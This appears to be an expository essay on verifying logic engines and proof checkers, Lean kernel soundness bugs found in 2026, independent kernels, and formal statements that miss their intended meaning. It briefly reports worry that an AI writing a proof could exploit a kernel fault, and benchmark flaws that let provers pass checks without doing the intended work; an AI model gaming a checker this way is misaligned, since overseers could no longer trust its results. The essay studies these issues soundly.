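A log for this formula needs only two lines. The first is "p". To check it, the checker assumes that p is false, and the first two conditions then require q to be both true and false. The second line is a contradiction, because once p is true, the last two conditions also require q to be both true and false. Real logs work in the same way but can be enormous. One common format, LRAT, also names the earlier lines that each step uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Several proof assistants have verified checkers for LRAT.

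Logs of this kind handle counting badly. Suppose three pigeons have to fit into two holes, with at most one pigeon in each. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if pigeon i is in hole j and 0 otherwise. Every pigeon needs a hole, and at least two pigeons must stay out of each hole:

```
xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ ≥ 1                             for each pigeon i
(1 - x₁ⱼ) + (1 - x₂ⱼ) + (1 - x₃ⱼ) ≥ 2     for each hole j
```

Adding all five inequalities cancels the variables and gives 6 ≥ 7. The same sum works for any number of holes, whereas proofs that use only "or" conditions grow exponentially. Pseudo-Boolean solvers work with such inequalities. They can add them, multiply them, divide them and round up, or reduce coefficients that are larger than necessary. The VeriPB format records these steps.

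*PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) imports VeriPB logs into Lean. The first version built a full Lean proof for every step. It took 20 seconds on a 233-line log and did not finish within a minute on logs of 554 lines or more. The second version proves once that a checking function is correct and then runs that function as compiled code, so its theorems also depend on the Lean compiler being correct.

The main test uses Paley graphs, which have a prime number of points and connect two points if their difference is a square in arithmetic modulo that prime. The task is to find the largest set of points with no connections between them. For the graph with 101 points, the largest set has five. Listing those five points proves that such a set exists. To prove that no set of six exists, the solver RoundingSat produced a log of almost 63,000 lines. It found the proof in 29 seconds, and Lean took 200 seconds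 to check it. For the larger graphs in the experiment, checking took between five and eight times as long as solving, even though the checker is simpler than the solver.

A log shows only that the inequalities have no solution. If the program that wrote them made a mistake, they might be unsolvable even though the graph has a set of six. Szeider therefore also proves in Lean that the inequalities represent the graph problem. The result is a theorem about the graph itself, which other Lean proofs can use.

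CakePB, an older checker for the same format, has a smaller trusted base. Its developers verified it in the proof assistant HOL4 and turned it into a standalone program with the verified compiler CakeML. CakePB prints a verdict that other proofs can't build on, so Szeider considers the two tools complementary. IsaSAT's developers instead verified the SAT solver itself in Isabelle, by refining an abstract description of the search into executable code.

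### Upgrades and answers that never come

| | Verified engine | Certificates and a verified checker |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | proof covers the whole engine | proof covers the checker, and the engine must record its steps |
| Speed | early prototypes slow, newest SQL engine fast | engine keeps its optimisations, but recording and checking take time |
| After an upgrade | developers must prove the changed code again | checker stays the same if the format does |
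| Missing answers | excluded if the theorem covers them | need a separate check |
| No answer | a theorem may guarantee that the engine stops | no guarantee |

A checker can be a larger project than a verified engine. Szeider's takes about 2,500 lines of Lean, more than the entire engine by Bonifati and colleagues. The checker's advantage is that it doesn't grow as the solver's developers add optimisations.

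Verifying an engine differs most from checking its answers when the engine is upgraded. Nemo's developers can change its algorithms every week without affecting the Lean checker, and if a change introduces an error into a derivation, the checker rejects the certificate. For a verified engine, even a small optimisation can require new lemmas. This matters less if AI agents can redo the proofs for a few thousand dollars, though that is still a lot for a weekly release. Tantow and colleagues suggest maintaining both a verified engine and a fast one, and testing whether they agree.

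Shahin built a version of Datalog inside Lean that turns every successful query into a checked theorem. When a search fails, a certificate checker has nothing to check. As with Vampire's timeouts, the failure doesn't settle the question, because the search may have run out of resources. An access system can keep a door shut until a certificate arrives, but an alarm system can't safely treat a missing answer as evidence that nothing is wrong.

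A verified engine can do better, since the proofs for the 2017 engine and for Lao and Trummer's engines cover termination. But an engine that always terminates may still take too long. Some of Lao and Trummer's specialised code was very fast on the database the agents had designed it for, but very slow in 24% of runs on databases the researchers had built independently. To fix this, the agents had to revise both the code and the proofs.

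### Rules about unnamed individuals

Many practical systems go beyond Datalog by allowing rules that assert that something exists without naming it, such as "every employee has a manager, who is also an employee". Engines process these existential rules with a method called the chase, which adds a new individual whenever a rule requires one and no suitable one exists. If the chase starts with this rule and a single employee, it never ends, because each new manager is also an employee and needs another manager.

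*The Chase in Lean* (Gerlach, 2026) presents a library of about 19,000 lines on such rules. Gerlach knows of no earlier machine-checked work on them. For rules without "or" in their heads, the library proves that the chase produces a universal model, which can be mapped into every other model and so contains no unnecessary commitments. It also proves that several conditions on the rules guarantee that the chase stops, and extends these conditions to rules that mention particular individuals.

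Errors in published work partly motivated the library. One paper claimed that a certain test on rules guarantees that the chase runs forever, but later researchers found a counterexample to the idea behind the proof and had to refine the test. Another classified a termination problem as much easier than it is, because the obvious procedure doesn't account for the requirement that the chase eventually apply every rule that remains applicable. The library doesn't yet verify an engine, but Gerlach says a verified reference implementation could be built on it directly in Lean.

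## Faults in proof checkers

Lean checked the proof of the Datalog certificate checker, and Rocq checked the proofs of the early verified engines. Neither check gives much assurance if the proof assistant accepts false theorems. In 2026, people, mostly with the help of AI, found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem.

### What a machine-checked proof rests on

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaborative project in Lean, uses the term "soundness bug" for a fault in the kernel that lets someone prove a false statement. People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving False, Lean's name for a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of False is enough to "prove" that the document program never lets Dora in, whatever its rules are.

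The kernel is a program, so the trusted base also includes whatever runs it. Lean's official kernel, written in C++, depends on a compiler, a runtime that manages memory, the GMP library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and the processor. A random hardware error is the least concerning of these, since it would have to turn a rejection into an acceptance and would be unlikely to recur on a second machine. A fault in the runtime is a more realistic concern. In April 2026, *who watches the watchers* by kirancodes described one found during tests of a verified program. When reading a file, Lean's runtime could reserve far too little memory for the data. The program's proof could not rule this out because it assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

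The trusted base also includes the theory, meaning Lean's axioms and rules of inference. If they contradict each other, even a perfect kernel accepts false theorems. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures mathematicians by citing a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner translated ZFC, the standard set theory, into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and translated a version of that type theory back into ZFC. The second translation also assumes that inaccessible cardinals, which are certain very large infinite sets, exist. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, cites an earlier proof that Lean's own theory is consistent under similar assumptions. That proof was about Lean 3 and does not directly cover some features of Lean 4, the current version.

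For some theorems, the consistency of a theory is enough to guarantee that what it proves is true. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) discusses statements that a program never does something forbidden. If such a statement were false, a finite run of the program would contain the violation, and the theory could prove, step by step, that the run reaches it. A consistent theory cannot prove both this and the safety theorem. For theorems of other forms, one has to make the stronger assumption that the theory is sound.

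### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. Nobody has found a counterexample.

Lean's developers were already dealing with a kernel fault when a "disproof" appeared. The kernel lacked a check to reject certain definitions that contained leftover variables. Patrick Hulin found the fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the fault only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already do damage in more direct ways. Comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs,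 was not affected.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file with a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it had no unfinished steps. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it to the developers, who had a fix ready within an hour (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

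The fault concerned inductive types, which a programmer defines by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This definition is nested because Tree occurs inside another type, List. The kernel replaces "List Tree" with an auxiliary type that it generates. If a type has a parameter that none of its values use, that parameter disappears from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. Nonsense there could lead to a proof of False. The fix adds the missing check.

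Comparator did not protect users this time, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. The file also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but the version that accepted the file was a week old and had a different fault. When a proof took a component out of a structured value, nanoda did not check the name of the type that the component supposedly came from. Kumar's file used both faults. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault shortly before, and the current version already fixed it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

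A third kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one. Carneiro wrote it in Lean to prove it correct, but its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. His proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura, who created Lean, says completing the proof would have exposed the fault.

Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered the fault, because the front end, which processes code before the kernel sees it, also checks the parameter. A program can avoid the front end by sending definitions directly to the kernel, so some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejects the idea because the kernel is supposed to be safe whatever the rest of the system sends it. An attacker could also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly.

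### The search for more faults

After this, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August they had fixed several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The search continued with OpenAI's internal models, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists further repairs on 21 August. Three of these repairs fixed mistakes that made it possible to prove False.

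One of these faults was in how the kernel reused the results of earlier comparisons. The kernel often tests whether two expressions are equal by computation, and the test sometimes fails to recognise that they are. To save time, if the kernel had found that a equals b and b equals c, it accepted that a equals c without testing it. The same comparison could therefore fail early in a run and succeed later. An attacker could use this difference to make the kernel generate an inconsistent induction rule for a type. The kernel now stores only the results of comparisons it has actually made.

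Another fault was in Lean's test for whether something is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal. If data could be extracted from those proofs, different data would also count as equal, so the kernel must prevent this. When the test could not determine whether something was a proposition, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the input, and the kernel did not apply this restriction. The mistake resembles treating an undefined blocked(eve1) as false.

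The remaining fault was in the runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free objects no longer in use. On a machine with enough memory, the counter could overflow and restart from zero. The runtime might then free an object that the kernel still needed, and a deliberately constructed input could turn this into a proof of False.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three faults need input built specifically to trigger them. They matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources but hardly matter to a team that compiles its own work. The developers also added checks that do not repair faults. For instance, the kernel now rechecks the induction rules it generates, which it used to install without a second check.

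Faults outside the kernel can be just as embarrassing. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a very short bogus proof that Lean marked as checked. Lean accepted it because the compiled code for a low-level function that extracts part of a string did not always match the function's mathematical definition. Users take this risk when they let compiled code settle part of a proof, and a better kernel would not remove it.

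Isabelle's December 2025 release had a similar problem. Isabelle users write "sorry" to mark a gap in an unfinished proof, and a batch build is supposed to reject any file that contains one. In that release, the build accepted such files because of a confusion between two options, as Makarius (2026) explained in the replacement's announcement, *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*. The fault was in the build tool, so even a correct kernel could not have prevented it.

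### Small kernels or second checkers

Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, sees the Collatz episode as evidence against Lean's design. Isabelle uses an approach Robin Milner developed about half a century ago, in which theorems are values of a protected data type. The programming language lets only the functions that implement the inference rules create these values, so the system does not have to store how it reached a theorem. Lean and Rocq instead build a proof object, the expression that the kernel checks.

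In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) complains that proof objects use a lot of memory. The main argument for them is that a separate program can check them again, but he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. In the Collatz case, nanoda accepted the proof too.

Paulson also complains that systems with proof objects tend to put too much into the kernel. Isabelle and its relatives assume a few basic principles and construct inductive types and recursive functions from them, outside the kernel. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles inductive types directly, and the Collatz fault was in that part of the kernel. He adds that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from pattern matching with recursive functions in its kernel.

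De Moura argues the opposite, that independent checkers still work, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs and the current version of nanoda no longer had its bug. He also values proof objects because they let the kernel run in a separate process from any malicious code that produced the proof. The fault fixed on 22 July supports this point, since it was harmless when the proof was checked separately.

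The faults that followed are a better test of independent checking than the Collatz file alone:

| Fault | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | catches it, but an old version had a second fault | affected |
| Mistakes fixed by 1 August | caught all of them | no result reported |
| Combined comparisons | caught both known exploits | no result reported |
| Test for propositions | accepted the false proof | believed to be unaffected |
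| Overflowing counter | unaffected | runs on the same runtime |

Paulson wrote on 30 July, before most of these results were known. The results show that a second checker can catch false proofs that pass the official kernel, so his comparison with the spare car no longer holds. However, the people who tested nanoda were looking for faults. Nobody in these cases believed a false theorem until nanoda rejected it.

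The test for propositions is a more serious problem for de Moura's argument than the Collatz file, because both kernels accepted the same false proof without anyone having to combine two unrelated bugs. Programmers who implement the same theory can make the same mistake, so two kernels are more likely to fail together than if their faults were independent. A third kernel would probably have helped here, since the developers believe that lean4lean rejects the proof. But lean4lean contained a copy of the Collatz fault and did not help there.

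De Moura has also cited a kernel fault from 2022 as one that independent checking caught. This example is hard to assess because, according to Carneiro, the external checkers for Lean 3 did not work with Lean 4, lean4lean was the first complete replacement, and nanoda's Lean 4 version came later. So whatever caught the fault in 2022 was probably not a complete independent kernel for Lean 4. A clearer example is the soundness bug that Carneiro found in the official kernel while proving parts of lean4lean correct.

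The record supports much of Paulson's complaint about large kernels. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. To make Lean 4 faster, the developers then added nested inductive types, large-number arithmetic and a built-in way to extract components from structured values. These additions introduced faults, and several of the 2026 faults involve them. But Lean 3 also used proof objects, so the added features caused the faults, and a system can store proofs without those features.

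Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, has since shown that much of the work Paulson describes is possible in Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the right rules. The tool also detected both exploits of the combined comparisons. The official kernel still handles inductive types directly, though the developers are working to simplify its logic.

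Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have very small kernels, to users whose main concern is soundness. He says that Isabelle has had more bugs than either, though still few, and far fewer than certain other systems. This fits Carneiro's explanation that soundness bugs turned up periodically in Rocq because many features interact in its kernel. But Paulson gives no counts, and the number of known faults also depends on how hard people look for them. Lean, for example, was the subject of a great deal of AI-assisted searching in 2026.

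### A kernel with a consistency proof

Paulson mentions a still safer option, a verified version of HOL Light called Candle. Lean got something comparable in October. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that version 4.35.0 comes with four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command exports a user's proofs and checks them with the official kernel and all four additional ones.

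Con-leche grew out of an experiment that Breitner began on 30 July, when he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory. The modified checker could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it. For con-leche, Claude wrote a new kernel in Lean and proved it consistent once and for all, under Breitner's close supervision.

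The theorem about con-leche is that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a collection of definitions, axioms and theorems, such as Mathlib. The model interprets types as sets and the expressions of a type as members of its set. A proof of a proposition is therefore a member of the proposition's set. The set for False is empty, so no environment con-leche accepts contains a proof of False.

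The theorem rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz file, because an environment that includes a proof of False has no model. It also covers Lean's rules, as far as con-leche implements them. It does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof, but rejecting a valid proof is inconvenient, not dangerous. In practice, con-leche accepts all of Mathlib.

The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because a consistent theory this strong cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians already rely on set theory, and a contradiction in it would be a far greater problem than a fault in Lean.

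The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. If a fault let that kernel accept a false theorem about con-leche, the proof would guarantee nothing. This seems unlikely to have happened by accident, because the known faults need specially constructed input. But an AI model wrote the proof, and some people worried that a model might exploit a kernel fault instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being asked to. Anyone who wants more assurance can recheck the proof with nanoda, which shares no code with the official kernel.

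Con-leche is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib, which Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems, with 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. In Carneiro's 2024 measurements, lean4lean was 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel.

However, the theorem covers only con-leche's source code. The running program is produced by Lean's compiler and uses Lean's runtime, so a fault like the overflowing counter could still affect it. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's runtime is unlikely to have the same faults as Lean's, so con-ron would probably reject a false proof that con-leche accepted because of a fault in Lean's runtime.

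Con-ron uses the same algorithm as con-leche, so it adds little protection against a mistake in con-leche's consistency proof. Con-ron's own proof also depends on Aeneas representing the Rust code correctly. Nanoda and lean4lean protect better against mistakes in the mathematics because neither was derived from con-leche. Carneiro's verification of lean4lean would be especially valuable because lean4lean's code follows the official kernel closely. De Moura expected him to finish within a few months of October. In early December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the theoretical part, but nobody had published it.

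### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in 175,187 files and without an accompanying mathematical paper. Breitner says that when people rushed to check it, they used con-leche.

With no paper to read, nearly all the confidence in such a proof has to come from the checkers. Nielsen objected that one of the proof's geometric conditions is defined so that it always holds, and concluded that the files prove nothing. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) agreed that the condition always holds but rejected Nielsen's conclusion. A proof can contain pointless steps and still be valid, just as a correct argument is still correct after "2 = 2" is added to it. If the kernel is sound and the final statement is the right one, the theorem holds whether or not anyone understands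 the steps in between.

Schiller compiled the whole archive without errors and found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also searched the files for keywords associated with bypassing the kernel, such as those for added axioms and unfinished proofs, and found no bypass. He used compiled Mathlib files from the official download, so he had to trust those files as well as the Lean program itself. He did not repeat the checks with independent kernels, but cites reports of such checks by the organisation that develops Lean, jointly with the Mathlib Initiative, and by Rubinstein.

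All this takes a lot of computing power. Schiller's build ran for 52 hours on 20 processor cores. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports running out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and declining to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has some 500,000 lines and took people about 20 years of work, while Anthropic's AI wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days.

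Independent checking is harder still at this size, because a user must first export the entire proof for the other kernels to read. De Moura says the current method does not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. His team is working on more compact export files and on letting external kernels recheck only what has changed.

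## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

Even a perfect checker could not have established that Alpöge's files are about the Riemann hypothesis. Schiller separates three questions about a checked proof: whether the conclusion follows in the formal theory, whether the checking software worked, and whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. A kernel without faults settles whether the conclusion follows, but not whether the statement has its intended meaning, because that meaning is in someone's head or in ordinary prose, which the kernel does not take as input.

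### A worthless theorem about Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, as in 20 = 7 + 13. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version in Lean and proved it. The version keeps the usual definitions of even and prime numbers and changes a single relation. Instead of p + q = n, it requires that nothing is left over when n is subtracted:

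```
(p + q) − n = 0
```

For ordinary integers the two conditions are the same. But Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero. The condition then means only that p + q is at most n, and p = q = 3 satisfies it for every n from 6 upwards:

| n | (3 + 3) − n in the integers | (3 + 3) − n in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 20 | −14 | 0 |

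The Lean proof uses 3 and 3 as the answer every time. It adds no axioms, leaves no gaps, and passed all six kernel checks in the online version of Comparator. Comparator tests whether a proof establishes a statement that the user already trusts, so it can't detect a mistake in the statement itself. Karazoupis also checked the answer 3 and 3 for 999,998 even numbers using exact integer arithmetic, and it was wrong for all but one of them.

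The theorem is true and no kernel made an error, but the theorem isn't Goldbach's conjecture. A logic program can have the same problem if its approximate specification allows too many answers, because a proof of correctness then rules out very few wrong ones.

### Statements that are too weak or too strong

Truncated subtraction is one of many conventions that can mislead a reader. Every Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib assigns default values where an operation is normally undefined, such as 0 for division by zero. *ProofVMM* (2026) reports a case in which Lean evaluated 12^(1/7) to 1, where a reader might expect the seventh root of 12. Lean treated 1/7 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0, and then evaluated 12⁰ to 1 without any warning.

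A formal statement can also be stronger than intended. Xena, the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's project, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With the letters changed, it is:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, but ℕ contains 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the line as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so a failed proof attempt reveals the mistake. A proof attempt doesn't reveal that a statement is too weak, because the weakness only makes the proof easier.

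This asymmetry limits how far a successful proof can confirm that its statement is the intended one. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against some errors, such as a faulty definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false. But if a definition let in an extra group, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and still provable.

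### A trivial step inside the Riemann proof

With the Riemann hypothesis, the odd part was inside the proof. Nielsen had objected that one of its geometric conditions is always true. A shortened version of Schiller's example shows why that does no harm:

```
structure Certificate (n : Nat) where
  shape : True
  sum   : n = 2 + 3

theorem five : 5 = 2 + 3 :=
  (Certificate.mk trivial rfl : Certificate 5).sum
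```

A certificate for n consists of a proof of True, which is always available, and a proof that n = 2 + 3, called "sum". The theorem uses only "sum", so including the trivial proof of True does not make the theorem's conclusion less certain.

An always-true premise does no harm, even in the statement of a theorem, because "if A, then P" is as strong as P when A is always true. A premise that is never true is dangerous, because "if A, then P" then holds whatever P is. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The Riemann theorem has no geometric premise, so the geometry cannot make it vacuous.

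Schiller also followed the condition through the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the proof directly or indirectly depends. The proof constructs evidence for the condition and passes it along, but Schiller found no step that extracts information from it. He did not test whether the proof would still compile without the condition.

Nielsen also objected that the files define an intermediate quantity, the height, by a formula chosen to fit. Schiller did not trace the height through the archive, but he shows that the objection fails in general, because a proof can be valid even if a quantity in it was defined to make it work. For example, to prove 2xy ≤ x² + y², we can choose h to be half of x² + y². Since (x − y)² is never negative, xy ≤ h, and doubling both sides gives the result.

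Nielsen did show that the definitions in the archive contain less geometry than their names suggest. Nobody can learn why the Riemann hypothesis holds from a condition that is always true, and Schiller had not found the steps the proof depends on. This is a serious gap for mathematicians who want to understand the result.

The Riemann Hypothesis is stated correctly. The statement comes from Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis long before the proof existed. So Alpöge did not have to write a new statement and risk accidentally making it easier to prove. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the archive proves exactly this statement.

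### Valid proofs about the wrong game

Mathematicians can agree on the definition of the zeta function, but a theorem about a physical or computer system also depends on a description of that system, which can be false.

In *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent learned the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. It wrote the rules as Lean definitions and then proved theorems about the games. In one game, a block has to reach an exit, and most actions use up part of a budget. The researchers gave one level a budget of 18, when winning takes at least 19, and another a budget of 35, when winning takes at least 36. The agent had to discover that neither level could be won.

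It proved this in all six runs, and the Lean kernel accepted every proof. In two runs, however, the agent also gave the wrong minimum cost, 20 for the first level and 47 for the second. In the first case, it had not noticed that a block collects fuel when it grows onto it. In the second, it thought that a shot had a limited range, when in fact the terrain had stopped it. The proofs were valid for games with those rules, but the real game had cheaper wins. When the researchers told the agent only that a cheaper win existed, it found both mistakes and proved new bounds. (Its new bound for the second level was 37, because it charged for the winning move, which is free.)

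An argument can also reach a correct number from false rules. Another run gave the right minimum of 19, but its rules let the block collect fuel where the real game does not allow it. When Pan and colleagues compared the proofs with moves generated by the game's own program, the argument from this run failed. The other five arguments held for the real game after some additions and repairs.

They also planted errors on purpose, to see which ones two checking methods would find. One method was a certificate checker written in Python. The other was checking in Lean, together with a separate audit of the theorem statements:

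| Planted error | Found by Python checker | Found by Lean and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Python and Lean models disagree | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Bound the wrong way round | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False rule in the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or wrong version of the model | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The audit caught the vacuous theorems, which the Lean kernel accepts even though their premises could never hold or their set of starting positions was empty. Neither method found any false rules, because both check the reasoning from the rules without comparing the rules to the game. So a provably sound engine can reach conclusions that are false about the world, even when every conclusion has a valid certificate.

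For impossibility proofs, the dangerous mistake is a model that is too strict. If the model leaves out an action that the real system allows, the real system may do what the model rules out. For instance, a proof that the document program never lets Dora in is no protection if an administrator can grant access in a way the rules don't cover.

The proof can still help find a false rule. Pan and colleagues planted a false rule in a model of the first level and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move on which the model and the game differed. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. When it also had a list of the rules used in the proof, it succeeded in 29 of 42, almost as often as when the researchers told it which rule was false (30 of 42). The second level was much harder, and the list raised successes only from 1 to 3 in 21 runs.

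### Why no program can translate every text faithfully

More and more formal statements come from AI systems that translate ordinary mathematical prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no such system can be reliable in every case. Their argument has three premises:

1. A faithful translator must decline to translate a claim about an object that does not exist.
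2. A text can define an object whose existence depends on an arbitrary polynomial equation.
3. No program can decide, for every such equation, whether the object exists.

If all three hold, no program can take any text and always either translate it faithfully or correctly decline.

To support the second premise, they imagine a textbook that starts with a polynomial p with integer coefficients. The book defines m as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity is school algebra, but it makes sense only if m exists.

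The third premise is a theorem. Polynomial equations can encode computations, so for any program there is a p such that the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. Nine unknowns are enough. The number m then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. No program can decide this in all cases, even with an imaginary device that tells whether any given run stops. Bastounis and colleagues also show that more complicated definitions of the same kind make the problem harder without limit.

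Lean can accept a translation that doesn't state what was intended. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, m doesn't exist, because the equation has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 for every n. But Mathlib's operation for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation gives m = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof of the remark.

The first premise is the most open to dispute. A translator could avoid deciding whether m exists by writing the assumption into the theorem: "if m exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1." Bastounis and colleagues would not count this as faithful, since the textbook asserts the remark unconditionally. But it may be safer than a faithful translation, because the reader can see the unproved assumption.

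The conclusion is also about a translator that must handle every text and may never answer "I don't know". No translator limited to what programs can do could meet that standard, but one could still be right about nearly everything people write. The failures so far have more ordinary causes. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of that book's target statements as formalised, but McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

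None of this affects a theorem whose formal statement someone has read and accepted. Bastounis and colleagues treat this case as a separate and much easier task. If the statement is right, any valid proof of it is enough, whatever its source. But a valid formal proof does not show that the accompanying prose argument is correct. In one test, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x + 1)(x − 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

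They found larger differences of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean files needs five and is therefore weaker. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but people who want to reuse the paper's stronger estimate can't rely on the Lean files for it.

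### How often formal statements are wrong

The best-studied formal statements are in benchmarks, collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, which produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have a mechanical proof of the fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its premises contradict each other.

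These numbers are not error rates, because several of the versions contain the same problems and many findings are only warnings, for instance that a formula divides by something that might be zero. The automatic checks also miss some errors because they can't tell whether a statement matches its source. The translation of one problem from a linear algebra textbook omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. In another benchmark, the source itself swaps two variables in a formula, so even a perfect translation would repeat the mistake.

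Such errors can make an AI prover look better or worse than it is. One earlier problem required that a sequence have no period shorter than N. The formal version counted 0 as a period of every sequence, so its premises contradicted each other and a prover could prove the statement without doing any of the intended mathematics. In other cases, a missing condition makes the statement false, so no prover can prove it.

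*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures how often new translations compile but fail a test of meaning. For one AI agent, this happened with 29.5% of statements, and human reviewers confirmed real translation errors in 23.8% of all statements. Feedback from Lean greatly increased the number of statements that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test of meaning. A team that counts only compiled statements would therefore overestimate its progress.

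Formal statements about software have similar problems. *SpecGuard* (2026) has AI models prove in Lean that a programming task is faulty because its tests conflict with its description. An expert examined 15 successful proofs from GPT-5.6 Sol and judged 12 faithful, one weak and two spurious. In one vacuous example, the test did conflict with the description, but the theorem did not mention the test and amounted to the claim that a copy is identical to its source.

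Sometimes the proved statement is correct but isn't the one people assume. Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code in the October 2026 release, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" might easily assume it does.

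### Ways to test a specification

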